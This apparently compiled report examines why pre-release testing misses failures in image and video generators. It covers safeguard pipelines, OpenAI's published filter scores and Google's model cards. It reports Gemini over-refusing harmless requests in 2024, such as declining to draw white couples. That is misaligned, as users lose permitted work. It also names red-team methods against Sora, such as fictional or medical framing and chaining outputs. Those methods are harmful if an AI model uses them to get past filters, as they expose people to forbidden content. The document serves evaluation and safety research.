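# Unanticipated failures of deployed multimodal AI systems, and why pre-deployment testing misses them

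## What counts as a failure that evaluators did not anticipate?

A multimodal AI system is a product that takes in or produces more than one kind of content, such as text, images, video or sound. The most familiar are image generators, which make a new picture from a written request or from a photo with instructions. OpenAI says its users make 4 billion images a week through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its interface for developers (Mediasat, *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs*, 2026).

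A failure counts as unanticipated here if it is a harmful or plainly wrong result in public use that the published tests neither looked for nor revealed. Users keep finding failures that developers' pre-release tests had not shown. In 2024 Google's Gemini generated historically inaccurate images of people, and in the winter of 2025-26 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced millions of sexualised edits of photos. The definition refers to published tests because outsiders can read little else about a company's testing. A failure that looks unanticipated to them may already have been described in an internal memo.

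### One request, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a photo of her brother to a chat assistant and types "make him king at a medieval banquet". The image model probably won't receive her exact words, because in many products a language model first expands or alters the request, which developers call prompt rewriting. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for programmers, gives the example of a request for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, which leaves open who wears the scarf. The rewritten version puts the scarf on the otter and adds that the animals should be cute and the style heartwarming.

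Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* includes an example in which the rewriter expands a short request for a raccoon in formal clothes, painted in the manner of Van Gogh, into two different texts of roughly a hundred words each. One describes a tuxedo and a whimsical mood, the other a black jacket and a proud posture. The rewriter is on by default for some of Google's models. It returns the new text only when the original has fewer than 30 words, so a programmer who sends a longer request cannot see what the model received.

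A company can use prompt rewriting to apply its policies as well as to add decorative detail. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes the rewriter that came with DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model that Microsoft retired in March 2026. The rewriter added guidance meant to steer requests away from public figures, trademarked characters and violent or sexual content, and to make the pictures more diverse. Customers could not switch it off, and the same request could come out differently each time.

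Safeguards are checks around the model that refuse a request or block an input or output. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. (A system card is a developer's account of how it built and tested a system. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a newer one for Images 2.6.) One check reads the request before it goes to the image system and can refuse it. A second, a model that OpenAI trained to reason about the company's content rules, examines the text and any uploaded photo and can stop the job before the image model starts. If both checks allow the request, the image model draws the picture. The second check then examines the picture and can withhold it.

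Video needs more checks. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scanned frames from the finished clip, a transcript of the sound and written descriptions of the scene for Sora 2, the video generator it launched in September 2025.

The last step is the interface, which is easy to overlook because it generates no content. A chat window shows the banquet to one person. At launch, OpenAI's Sora app also had a public feed, comments, profiles and messaging, and the company applied stricter thresholds to what appeared in the feed. A clip that is harmless as a private joke can become harmful once strangers can see it and share it.

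### Faults in a step, and between steps

Any of these steps can fail on its own. The rewriter can change the meaning of a request, a check can have the wrong threshold, or the model can draw a hand with six fingers. Other failures come from how the steps combine. Suppose the brother is fifteen. The first check passes the sister's request because nothing is wrong with a banquet. The rewriter then adds a goblet of wine to fill in the scene. The output check looks for nudity and gore, finds neither, and passes the image. The user now has a realistic image of an actual schoolboy drinking, although each step met its specification. The order of the steps matters because a filter that runs after the rewriting, as Microsoft's did, would at least check the text that includes the goblet.

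In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) used two methods from safety engineering to look for both sorts of fault. They interviewed eight people who build, evaluate or release image generators, held workshops with 15 artists, and modelled the product as a prompt filter, an image model and an output filter. In failure mode and effects analysis, the analyst lists how each part could fail. This method found 14 ways, such as a filter that follows one social group's norms and serves another group badly. In system-theoretic process analysis, the analyst maps who or what controls each part, including people, and looks for instructions that would do harm if they were wrong, late or missing. This added 16 entries. For instance, a badly chosen threshold on the prompt filter could leave a user with no image or an unsafe one. Some entries involved no software, such as one team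 giving another its requirements too late, or the two misunderstanding each other.

The researchers wrote these lists as illustrations, without an inside view of a particular product, so the counts don't measure anything. The principle behind the lists is older than AI and fairly well settled. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the history of industrial safety, where engineers once examined each component and judged the whole system by the sum of the results. That worked for hazardous materials in a confined process, but it works badly where people and software interact very freely, as they do with a public image generator.

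### What testing before release involves

Pre-deployment testing is everything a developer or outside tester does to find faults before the public can use a system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, notes that most of this testing happens in controlled settings. It adds that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so passing a test once proves less than it would for a calculator.

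Red teaming is the part of testing in which people or programs try to make a system produce what it should not. Their main tool is the adversarial prompt, a request written to draw out such a result. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts red teaming with benchmarks, which give a system a fixed set of tasks. Red teamers can adapt to the product they are testing. What they find depends on who they are, what instructions they had and how many rounds of attack they could make. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, since testers with little access or few resources often miss bugs.

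Companies organise much of their pre-deployment testing by policy category, meaning a class of forbidden content. In the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI reports results for nine categories: sexual content, hate, violence and gore, extremism, self-harm, political content, abuse, wrongdoing, and an "other" category that covers religious figures and compromising fakes of real people. An image that is merely inaccurate has no obvious place among them. For example, a picture of a medieval European king eating potatoes, which reached Europe only after Columbus, is historically wrong but breaks no content rule.

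Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used in testing and those met in use. Evaluators sometimes create it deliberately. OpenAI wrote the prompts for its Images 2.5 evaluation to provoke forbidden pictures, and warns that the results do not represent how often such prompts arise in real traffic. That is sensible if the aim is to stress the safeguards, but it leaves out the sister with her banquet and everyone else who wants nothing forbidden. Shift can also come from the product around the prompt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), though concerned with much graver dangers, makes the relevant point that benchmarks may omit the users, permissions and combinations of components that determine what a system does elsewhere.

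### Four ways to miss a failure

Weidinger and colleagues break a directed evaluation into steps. The evaluator chooses a target (such as a risk of harm), turns it into something observable, measures it, and judges the result against a standard such as "safe enough". Evaluators can miss a failure at each step, which gives four kinds of unanticipated failure. The examples are invented.

- Nobody imagined it. A colouring-book app turns family snapshots into line drawings and keeps the number plate of the car legible.
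- Somebody imagined it, and nobody tested it. A team lists forged prescriptions as a danger, writes its test prompts in English, and the product draws them for anyone who asks in Portuguese.
- Somebody tested it, and the test counted it as a pass. A generator illustrates a leaflet for new parents with a baby asleep face down on a pillow, and the grader, finding no nudity or violence, marks the picture safe.
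- The company knew and shipped anyway. Testers report that a photo editor strips photographers' watermarks, the repair would take a month, and the launch goes ahead on schedule.

The distinction matters because these failures need very different remedies. Adding test prompts would help with the prescriptions if some were in Portuguese. It would not help with the sleeping baby unless the grader also changed, or with the watermarks, where the testing had already worked.

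Deciding which kind of failure a real case belongs to requires documents. A system card can rule out the first kind, a hazard nobody had imagined, if the developer named the hazard there before launch. If the card gives no result for that hazard, "untested" is the natural reading, though the company may have run a test and not published the figures. An earlier warning, such as a letter from a charity or an academic paper, proves that the idea was available, but not that the evaluators had read it. For a wrongly scored failure, the best evidence would be the test prompts, with the images and the scores they received. Without those, outsiders cannot tell whether a category that scored well and then failed in public had a lenient grader or prompts that were too easy. In the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors.

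Knowing acceptance is the hardest to establish, partly because it comes in degrees. In the evaluation of Images 2.5, 1.09% of the adversarial prompts given to one of its two versions produced a forbidden picture that the safeguards would have let through. By publishing that figure and releasing the product, OpenAI openly accepted a rate of failure on a test built to be hard, but it did not necessarily accept any particular picture that later reached the public. General disclaimers don't establish acceptance of a particular failure either. In the Sora 2 card, OpenAI warns that some harmful behaviour may still get around its safeguards, but that warning would fit nearly any failure.

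Whether a failure counts as unanticipated depends largely on how specifically one describes it. The makers of the colouring-book app surely had "privacy" on a list somewhere, but they may not have thought of number plates. A workable rule is to count a hazard as anticipated only if somebody described it closely enough to write a test for it. "Privacy" is too broad to meet that standard, so the list would have needed an entry such as "legible number plates in drawings made from snapshots". The rule is somewhat generous to companies, since a broad heading ought to prompt somebody to think of the narrower cases under it. But if headings as broad as "misuse" were enough, no failure would ever count as unanticipated.

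Even with this rule, outsiders often cannot tell whether a failure was unanticipated. Rismani and colleagues observe that companies generally treat faults in their internal processes as confidential, which is why the research literature has so little on them. A late handover between teams can produce the same bad image as a failure to imagine the problem. A company's own account of what went wrong may settle the matter, but the company writes it after the embarrassment and has an obvious reason to say it did not foresee the problem rather than admit that it knew. A single dated memo can show that someone had thought of a problem, but no document can quite prove that nobody had. The label "unimagined" is therefore provisional, and new evidence will mostly move cases out of that category.

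### What a list of public failures leaves out

Any collection of famous failures is shaped by how the cases came to notice, which is called a selection effect. When testers catch a fault before release, the developer fixes or blocks it, and usually nobody outside hears of it. The public can discover only the faults that testing missed. Suppose one developer's tests find 990 of 1,000 faults and another's find 5 of 15. Each leaves ten for the public to discover, so a newspaper's list of ten failures would look the same for both, although the first developer missed one fault in a hundred and the second missed two in three.

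News coverage also filters the cases. Rao and colleagues record a complaint from a participant in the NIST workshops that monitoring concentrates on incidents, which depend heavily on what the press reports. A wrong picture of a celebrity will spread, while the picture of the sleeping baby in the leaflet may never reach anyone who recognises the danger. High volume, on the other hand, can make failures look more common than they are. At 4 billion images a week, a fault that occurs once in a million images still turns up about 4,000 times, and a handful of screenshots is enough for a scandal. Neither the number of listed cases nor the attention each one receives shows how often testing fails. Calculating that rate would require the number of faults caught before release, which companies seldom publish.

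Problems caught before release occasionally become public. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 briefly describes one example. Before launching the model in April 2026, OpenAI tried prompts for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances, and asked a bioweapons expert to judge the results. In a few cases, the expert found them accurate enough to be potentially helpful. OpenAI wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and applied it to all of the system's inputs and outputs.

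## How are image and video generators tested before release?

In most published safety tests of image and video generators, evaluators collect prompts meant to produce forbidden content, run them through a model, decide which results break the rules, and count how many of those the safeguards catch. OpenAI published figures from such tests for Sora 2, ChatGPT Images 2.0 and Images 2.5. Google mostly describes its tests in words rather than figures.

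### Few tests to borrow

In 2023, a company testing a video generator had almost no existing safety evaluations to work from. Weidinger and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, collected every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of up to October that year and sorted them by the type of output examined. Three quarters of the evaluations covered text, only four evaluations covered audio, and the researchers found none for video. Even well-studied risks had little coverage outside text. Of 83 evaluations of how systems represent groups of people, 60 examined only text. The researchers don't assume their list was complete, but it would have to be missing a large number of evaluations to change these overall findings.

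They called this shortage a multimodal gap and described two other gaps. Several risks, including leaks of private information, had few tests of any kind. Most existing tests examined a model's output in isolation, but not how people used the model or what happened when a whole society used it.

Tests written for text don't transfer easily to pictures. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of the caption "these smell bad", which is harmless beside a photo of a skunk and possibly harassment beside a photo of a group of people. Checking the caption and the photo separately would find nothing wrong. An image generator also has to fill in details that a sentence can leave open. If someone asks for a picture of a wedding, the system has to choose the clothes and the building, and those choices reflect a particular culture.

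Developers have since built their own video tests, so the 2023 count is out of date, but coverage is still patchy. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, complain that evaluations tend to cover only one kind of content or one kind of attack. They tested six models, including the image generators Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, under a shared protocol. The models did well on standard benchmarks, but the worst safety rates fell below 6% under adversarial testing. The image generators remained fragile when prompts were hostile or merely ambiguous.

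### Sora 2: testing the filters

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes three sources of test prompts for the first Sora, the video generator that preceded Sora 2. Some came from an early-access programme in which more than 300 users made over 500,000 requests. Red teamers supplied others, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote the rest to cover cases that rarely arise naturally, such as unintentionally racy videos.

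The only test prompts OpenAI mentions for Sora 2 came from red teaming. External testers tried to produce sexual content, violence, extremism, self-harm, political persuasion and other forbidden material. They also uploaded forbidden images and attacked the product's safeguards directly. OpenAI used their findings to adjust its prompt filters, lists of blocked words and thresholds. It then built a scored test from thousands of red-team prompts, sorted by use case and policy category. OpenAI doesn't say whether it had also used some of these prompts to tune the filters. If it had, the scores would somewhat overstate how well the filters work.

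OpenAI then made the videos by running the prompts through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, which usually means a model without training to refuse. This makes sense if the aim is to test the filters, because they can't be tested on videos the model refuses to make. But the results don't show how often the public version of Sora 2 would have made a forbidden video.

OpenAI then had the videos graded, without saying whether people or a model did the grading, and turned the results into an automated test of the filters. (For the first Sora, some checks sampled one or two frames per second. OpenAI gives no rate for Sora 2.)

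OpenAI scored the filters on recall, which is the share of unsafe outputs they caught, and on the share of harmless videos they allowed. The second score shows how well the filters avoid over-refusal, which means blocking or declining harmless requests.

| Category | Unsafe videos blocked (recall) | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
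| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |

The two measures have to be read together, because a filter could get perfect recall by blocking every video, or avoid blocking harmless videos by blocking nothing. Engineers can usually improve one score by moving a threshold, but doing so worsens the other. OpenAI seems to have chosen caution for its self-harm filters, which missed 3 in 1,000 unsafe videos and blocked 54 in 1,000 harmless ones. Thresholds can't explain all the differences between categories. Violence and gore had the lowest recall, and three other categories scored better on both measures, so violent content was probably harder to judge.

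The table's only row on real people's likenesses covers sexual content, although the red teamers had also tested OpenAI's wider rules on likeness.

The first Sora card gives more raw counts, which make the two kinds of error easier to see. OpenAI tested a classifier that was supposed to reject pictures of real children while allowing adults and cartoons. It caught 1,555 of 1,589 pictures of real children, a recall of 97.9%. It also flagged 366 of the 3,385 pictures that it should have allowed, and 323 of those showed fictitious children. As a result, only 81% of the pictures it flagged showed real children, a figure known as its precision. Most people would accept that many false alarms to protect children, but they might object to the same rate in a filter for political content, where a false alarm blocks a legitimate opinion.

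### Images 2.0: one run, several scores

Before releasing ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, OpenAI tested the model together with its safeguards. It designed prompts to produce forbidden images in every policy category. OpenAI evidently let the model generate images even when the prompt check would have refused the request, since it reports how many of the finished images each check would have caught.

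An automated grader, a model that judges outputs in place of a person, decided which images broke the rules. OpenAI set it to reason at length and took the consensus of ten judgements. Repeating the judgement removes some random error, but a grader that doesn't recognise an extremist symbol will probably miss it all ten times. Recall covers only the images that the grader judged unsafe, so it would also exclude any unsafe image that the grader wrongly passed.

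The grader found that 685 of 3,112 images, or 22.0%, violated policy. OpenAI then counted how many of those 685 the checks would have caught. It published the totals and the two entries in the row for images that the image check missed, from which the other entries can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Prompt check caught it | Prompt check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image check caught it | 469 | 129 | 598 |
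| Image check missed it | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The image check caught 87.3% of the violating images, and the prompt check caught 77.2%. Together they caught 658, or 96.1%. The prompt check caught only 60 images that the image check had missed.

Both checks missed 27 of the violating images, or 3.9%. The image check missed 12.7% and the prompt check missed 22.8%, so if their mistakes were independent, both would have missed about 2.9%, or 20 images. Multiplying the error rates therefore overstates the protection, because an image that gets past one check is a little more likely than average to get past the other. The prompt check caught 77% of all violating images, but only 69% of those that the image check had missed.

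This is weak evidence that the checks share a blind spot, because the excess is only seven images, about the most that chance would plausibly produce. A company should still measure its checks together, because two checks that enforce the same written policy could easily share a misunderstanding of it.

OpenAI also reports that 99.1% of the outputs were safe. That sounds a good deal better than 96.1%, but both figures describe the same run and the same 27 images. Recall compares them with the 685 violating images:

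27 ÷ 685 = 3.9% missed, so recall is 96.1%.

"Safe output" compares them with everything the model drew:

27 ÷ 3,112 = 0.9% unsafe, so safe output is 99.1%.

The second calculation, safe output, counts 2,427 images that the grader had judged harmless as successes. It would still have been 78% with every filter switched off. If OpenAI had added another 3,112 harmless prompts, safe output would have risen to 99.6% without any change in recall. Recall is therefore the better measure of the filters, though safe output better reflects what somebody sending these particular prompts would receive.

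The difference matters for the product's thinking mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before it draws. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a bad request into a harmless picture where possible. So few of its images violated policy that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect enough violations to measure. Of 6,944 images, 464 (6.7%) violated policy, and the checks caught 406 of them. Recall was therefore only 87.5%, but safe output was 99.2%, slightly higher than in the ordinary mode.

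Thinking mode looks much worse than the ordinary mode when the two are compared by recall, but about equal when they are compared by safe output. The images missed in thinking mode may be subtler, since training has already prevented many of the blatant ones. However, thinking mode also relies more heavily on that training, and if users find a phrasing that defeats it, the filters might not make up for it. In this mode, the checks missed 58 images, hardly more than the 56 or so expected if their errors were independent.

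OpenAI gives no over-refusal figure for either mode. That is a serious omission, because a system that blocked every image would score 100% on both recall and safe output. Readers can't tell from the published results how many of the 2,427 harmless images the checks would have withheld.

### Images 2.5: comparing two products

In September 2026, OpenAI gave adversarial prompts to the two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, and to Images 2.0 for comparison. It sorted each result into one of three outcomes: the model drew something safe, the safeguards blocked the request or the image, or an unsafe image would have reached the user.

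| System | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

OpenAI no longer reports recall, but dividing the blocked share by the sum of the last two columns gives an estimate of about 95% for Sunburst and 93% for the other two, assuming everything the safeguards blocked was unsafe. OpenAI again does not report over-refusal.

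The apparent improvement on Images 2.0 could be due to chance. OpenAI used a McNemar test, which compares two systems on the same prompts and counts only those where their outcomes differ. It found no statistically significant difference in the share of unsafe images shown, either overall or in any category. Some categories were evidently small. The extremism percentages are consistent with a set of as few as 39 prompts, in which case one image would change the percentage by 2.56 points.

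Averages also hide large differences between categories. In the sexual category, Sunburst drew a safe image for only 10.4% of the prompts, and the safeguards blocked nearly all the rest. In the hate category, it drew a safe image for 87.7%, which left far fewer images for the safeguards to block. The safeguards performed worst in the wrongdoing category, where they blocked 10.2% of attempts and another 2.86% would have reached the user. They therefore caught about 78% of the unsafe images in that category, compared with the overall estimate of 95%.

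In April, 0.9% of the adversarial prompts given to Images 2.0 led to an unsafe image that would have reached the user. In September, the figure was 1.64%. OpenAI doesn't explain the change. The prompts may have been harder, the grader may have been stricter, the safeguards may have changed, or the second run may have used a different mode. Scores from different system cards therefore can't be reliably compared, even for the same product.

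OpenAI warns in both Images cards that the results don't represent real traffic, and says that the Images 2.5 findings "apply to a fixed adversarial test set". Multiplying 1.09% by the billions of pictures that ChatGPT users make each week therefore wouldn't give a valid estimate of how many are harmful. A fixed set is useful for comparing two models because both are tested on the same prompts, but it doesn't grow as people invent new uses. If engineers keep adjusting their safeguards against it, the scores may also improve faster than the product does.

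### From matching categories to judging outcomes

In both Images cards, OpenAI says it has moved away from "raw taxonomy-matching" and towards judging the real risk of harmful output. OpenAI doesn't describe the old procedure, but taxonomy matching normally means checking whether a classifier put a request or an image in the right policy category. An outcome-based test is instead scored on what the user would have received.

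Suppose someone asks for a gory car crash, the prompt check lets the request through, and the model draws a dented bumper. If testers judge the check by the prompt, it failed because it missed a request for gore, but if they judge it by the image, it didn't fail because the picture is harmless. A request can also match no prohibited category and still lead to an image that a reasonable person would call harmful.

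The three outcomes reported for Images 2.5 reflect this change. OpenAI also says in that card that it had evaluated how harms appear in production, which is a sensible way to choose test prompts, but it doesn't describe the harms it found or how they changed the test.

Judging outcomes fixes the mismatch between a classifier's labels and the final picture, but it can't fix gaps in the rules that define a bad outcome. The April grader still judged whether an image violated OpenAI's policy, and the September results are still sorted by policy. If an image is harmful in a way that no policy mentions, the test will probably record it as safe.

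### Problems that testing caught

Testing uncovered serious problems in the first Sora before its launch. Red teamers in nine countries attempted more than 15,000 generations between September and December 2024, while OpenAI was still building the safeguards. They found that a medical, science-fiction or fantasy setting made it easier to get sexual content. They also took the most worrying video from one attempt and built the next attempt from it, which produced forbidden content that a single prompt couldn't. OpenAI added protections in response. A fixed list of prompts would probably have missed the second method, because each step depended on the previous output.

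OpenAI's biological test of Images 2.0 is perhaps the best example. After an expert found that a few infographics might help a novice make dangerous substances, OpenAI assembled 772 similar images to test the model that monitors inputs and outputs. The monitor's recall and precision were comparable to those of OpenAI's safeguards for text, though the company published neither figure. For Images 2.5, OpenAI went further by adapting existing exams for language models. It asked the image model to draw its working and final answer to a biology or cybersecurity question, then graded the answer. Neither version reached the level that OpenAI calls High, but the company kept the biological safeguards.

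The cybersecurity test was new. In April, OpenAI had instead argued that image models pose no meaningful cybersecurity risk because they can't write and run code in a way that would let attacks grow.

These tests succeeded partly because biological weapons were already on OpenAI's list of severe risks, which gave testers a reason to request infographics about toxins and hire an expert who could judge them. Testing works well when evaluators know roughly what a bad result would look like and can find someone qualified to recognise it.

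### What Google discloses

Google often issues model cards, its counterpart to system cards, but they contain much less about safety results. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists the image generator Nano Banana 2.1, dated October 2026, and the video model Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, dated November.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) is typical of the cards from the preceding months. It compares the model with competitors on 13 kinds of task, such as visual design and editing several characters at once. People judged pairs of images side by side, and Google turned their choices into scores with margins of error. For safety, the card lists evaluations during and after training, red teaming by specialists, tests by people outside the development team, and a review before release. It names six kinds of forbidden content but doesn't give a safety score or the number of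 prompts.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (February 2026) follow the same pattern. The 2026 card refers readers to the underlying language model for more detail on safety. The scores in the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* measure text that the model writes in response to text or pictures. They are reported as changes from an earlier model, so they don't show the absolute failure rate.

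Model cards for video generators are no more detailed than those for image generators. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) reports quality comparisons on 1,000 text prompts and 646 image prompts, but its one sentence on safety results says only that safety hadn't worsened since Veo 3.1. Without a score for Veo 3.1, that reveals very little. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Model Card* gives more detail about who did the testing. Internal and external red teams looked for weaknesses, a group outside the development team ran separate evaluations, and a company safety council reviewed the results. According to Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report*, the company chose which risks to assess partly from real-world incidents.

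Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) names two areas of safety work: deliberate misuse, and failures that arise "through benign use". The second goes beyond OpenAI's cards, whose scores for Sora 2, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 don't measure how often an ordinary request leads to a harmful picture. Google publishes no results for either area, but it did hold back the ability to change what a person in a video says while it worked out how to release that function safely.

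The lack of scores makes Google's testing harder to check after something goes wrong, though it doesn't prove that Google tests less than OpenAI. If OpenAI reports 95% recall for violence and users then find violent videos everywhere, outsiders can question that figure, but they can't do the same with a list of testing activities.

Google's three image cards also treat factual accuracy as a quality issue. They recommend the models for "historically accurate scenes" and list factuality as both a tested capability and a known weakness. None of their six safety policies covers historically inaccurate images.

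## Why did Gemini draw historically wrong people in 2024?

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War. Google had adjusted Gemini to show a wider range of people, and the adjustment also affected requests that did not call for one. This is over-correction, in which a fix for one fault causes the opposite fault in cases it should not have changed.

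### Three weeks in February

Google added image generation to its chatbot, then named Bard, on 1 February 2024 (the date on its post *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features*). Google's main launch announcement, *Bard’s latest updates*, promised "wide-ranging visuals" and described protections against violent, offensive and sexually explicit content, as well as a filter to stop the chatbot from drawing named people. It didn't mention historical accuracy.

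Within three weeks, users were posting the failures. Robertson's *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* describes how a former Google employee shared results for "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman" in which nearly all the women looked like people of colour. Right-wing accounts took up the complaint and requested historical figures. When a colleague of Robertson's asked for a German soldier from 1943, Gemini drew what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Asked for a US senator from the 1800s, it drew what looked like Black and Native American women, although no woman served in the Senate until 1922.

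Gemini's results were inconsistent. Robertson asked for the Founding Fathers and got almost exclusively white men, but Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports tests in which people of colour appeared among both the Founding Fathers and the popes. Gemini also refused some requests. Users found that it would draw a glamour shot of a Chinese, Jewish or South African couple but not of a white one. When Engadget asked for historically accurate popes, Gemini drew nothing. Some of these refusals may have been hasty fixes, since Google had said on 21 February that it was working on the problem immediately.

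Google switched off pictures of people on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. The next day a senior vice president, Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two causes:

- Google had tuned Gemini to vary the people it drew, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".
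- Over time, the model became far more cautious than Google had intended. It treated some harmless prompts as sensitive and refused them entirely.

The excess caution is a form of over-refusal, and it probably explains why Gemini didn't draw white couples. Raghavan doesn't say what changed "over time" or whether that happened after the launch. If the change came after the launch, no test before release could have found it.

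Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the responses were "completely unacceptable", in a memo quoted by Fortune (2024). At an event in San Francisco, cofounder Sergey Brin said the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI...*. Brin was speaking offhand, not presenting the result of an investigation, but he had access to the people who had built the feature.

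### A correction that ignores context

Google had a real problem to fix, because image generators learn from captioned pictures and often exaggerate the stereotypes in them. Robertson cites a 2023 Washington Post investigation in which the prompt "a productive person" produced only white people, nearly all of them men. Raghavan argues that someone who asks for football players probably wants to see more than one ethnicity, especially since Gemini has users worldwide.

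The simplest correction would be to request a mix of ethnicities whenever a prompt mentions a person. The table compares three invented systems: one without a correction, one that applies this rule every time, and one that applies it only where the prompt leaves ethnicity open. Raghavan used the football players and the veterinarian as examples, and Robertson's colleague requested the soldier.

| Prompt | No correction | Correction every time | Correction only where ethnicity is open |
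|---|---|---|---|
| "a football player" | Nearly always one ethnicity: fails | A range: passes | A range: passes |
| "a white veterinarian with a dog" | White veterinarian: passes | A range: fails | White veterinarian: passes |
| "a German soldier from 1943" | White soldier: passes | A range: fails | White soldier: passes |

Suppose evaluators test only generic prompts, such as "a football player" and "a doctor". They generate 20 images for each prompt and count a pass if more than one ethnicity appears. The system that always applies the correction gets a perfect score, although it fails the other two prompts in the table. The uncorrected system handles those two properly but scores close to zero. A system that corrects only where it should would get the same perfect score as one that always corrects, so the test gives engineers no reason to build the better one.

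Adding historical prompts to this test without changing the scoring would make the problem worse, because an image of a racially mixed group of 1943 German soldiers would count as a success.

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how a correction of this kind affects historical pictures. They assembled 756 examples of groups who took part in historical events, 600 labelled by race and 156 by gender, and used Wikipedia to establish who had been there. They asked the image generators DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion to draw each group with and without an added request for diversity, and used software to sort the faces by apparent race or gender. One of their measures is how often a picture correctly includes or leaves out each of seven racial groups.

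DALL-E 3 got 64.9% of the racial groups right with no added request and 56.5% with one, a fall from roughly 4.5 groups in seven to 4. Stable Diffusion started from a similar score and lost only three to five points, perhaps because it follows instructions less closely. If so, a blunt correction reduces accuracy more as models get better at following instructions.

These scores are rough because software that judges race from a drawn face makes mistakes, and two people who checked a sample of the historical labels found about 7% of them wrong. But the same errors affect the pictures drawn with and without the request, so they can't easily explain the drop.

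Wan and colleagues also tried two remedies on DALL-E 3. Telling a language model to think step by step before writing the image prompt returned racial accuracy to about its original level, but did little for gender. In some cases, the language model's reasoning correctly stated that only men had taken part in an event, then included a plan to change that. Giving it relevant Wikipedia passages worked better, raising racial accuracy to about 69%, higher than with no diversity request. This suggests that missing facts were a bigger problem than too little reasoning.

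### What Google confirmed and what outsiders inferred

Google confirmed that the feature used an image model called Imagen 2 and had been tuned to show a range of people, without accounting for prompts where that would be wrong. It didn't say how the tuning worked. Outsiders inferred that Gemini rewrote prompts to add words such as "diverse".

The inference is plausible because Gemini introduced its images to Robertson as "diverse US senators from the 1800s", although Robertson had asked only for a senator. A rewriter could have added "diverse" to the prompt, but the chatbot could also have written the description separately.

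Imagen 2's test results support the same conclusion. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on the next model, describes a test in which both models drew 100 images for each of 140 professions. Imagen 2 gave 71% of its people one of the three lightest tones on a ten-step skin-tone scale and almost never used the two darkest. A model with that tendency seems unlikely to have produced the varied soldiers by itself, so something in the Gemini product, possibly a rewriter or extra training, probably caused it to do so. However, Google may have tested a different version of Imagen 2 from the one it launched in February.

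Rewriting prompts for diversity was certainly in use elsewhere, since Microsoft documented it for DALL-E 3, and users had already complained about it. The related threads listed under vasyl's *AI Bias and Safety* (2024), a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, include a 2022 complaint that OpenAI was changing prompts to make them more diverse. In another thread, active in January 2024, a user asks why DALL-E 3's rewriter is so focused on ethnicity.

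If Gemini rewrote the prompts, evaluators who tested Imagen 2 alone would have seen no wrongly drawn soldiers, however many historical prompts they tried. To find the error, they would have had to type the same prompts into the finished chatbot.

"Untested" best describes this failure on the available evidence. Brin blamed the testing, and Raghavan said Google had overlooked exceptions. We don't know whether anyone at Google had thought of historical groups before the launch. People had already complained on forums about clumsy diversity edits, but their complaints about ethnicity were too general to count as anticipating a Black Nazi soldier.

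### Testing where a fix should not act

A fix for a known fault also needs to be tested on cases where it should do nothing. A paired test includes prompts where the fix should apply and prompts where it shouldn't. For example, it counts variety in the people drawn as a success for "a doctor" and as an error for "the Founding Fathers".

A year after the Gemini failure, OpenAI published a test of this kind in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), comparing DALL-E 3 with its successor, 4o image generation. OpenAI generated 20 images from each generic prompt and counted how many prompts produced people of more than one race. Separately, it used prompts such as "the founding fathers" and measured how often the people shown matched the expected description.

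| | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Generic prompts for one person that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| People matched the expected description | 92% | 97% |

Both scores rose, so greater variety doesn't have to reduce historical accuracy. OpenAI doesn't report how many historical prompts it used, which makes the five-point gain hard to judge.

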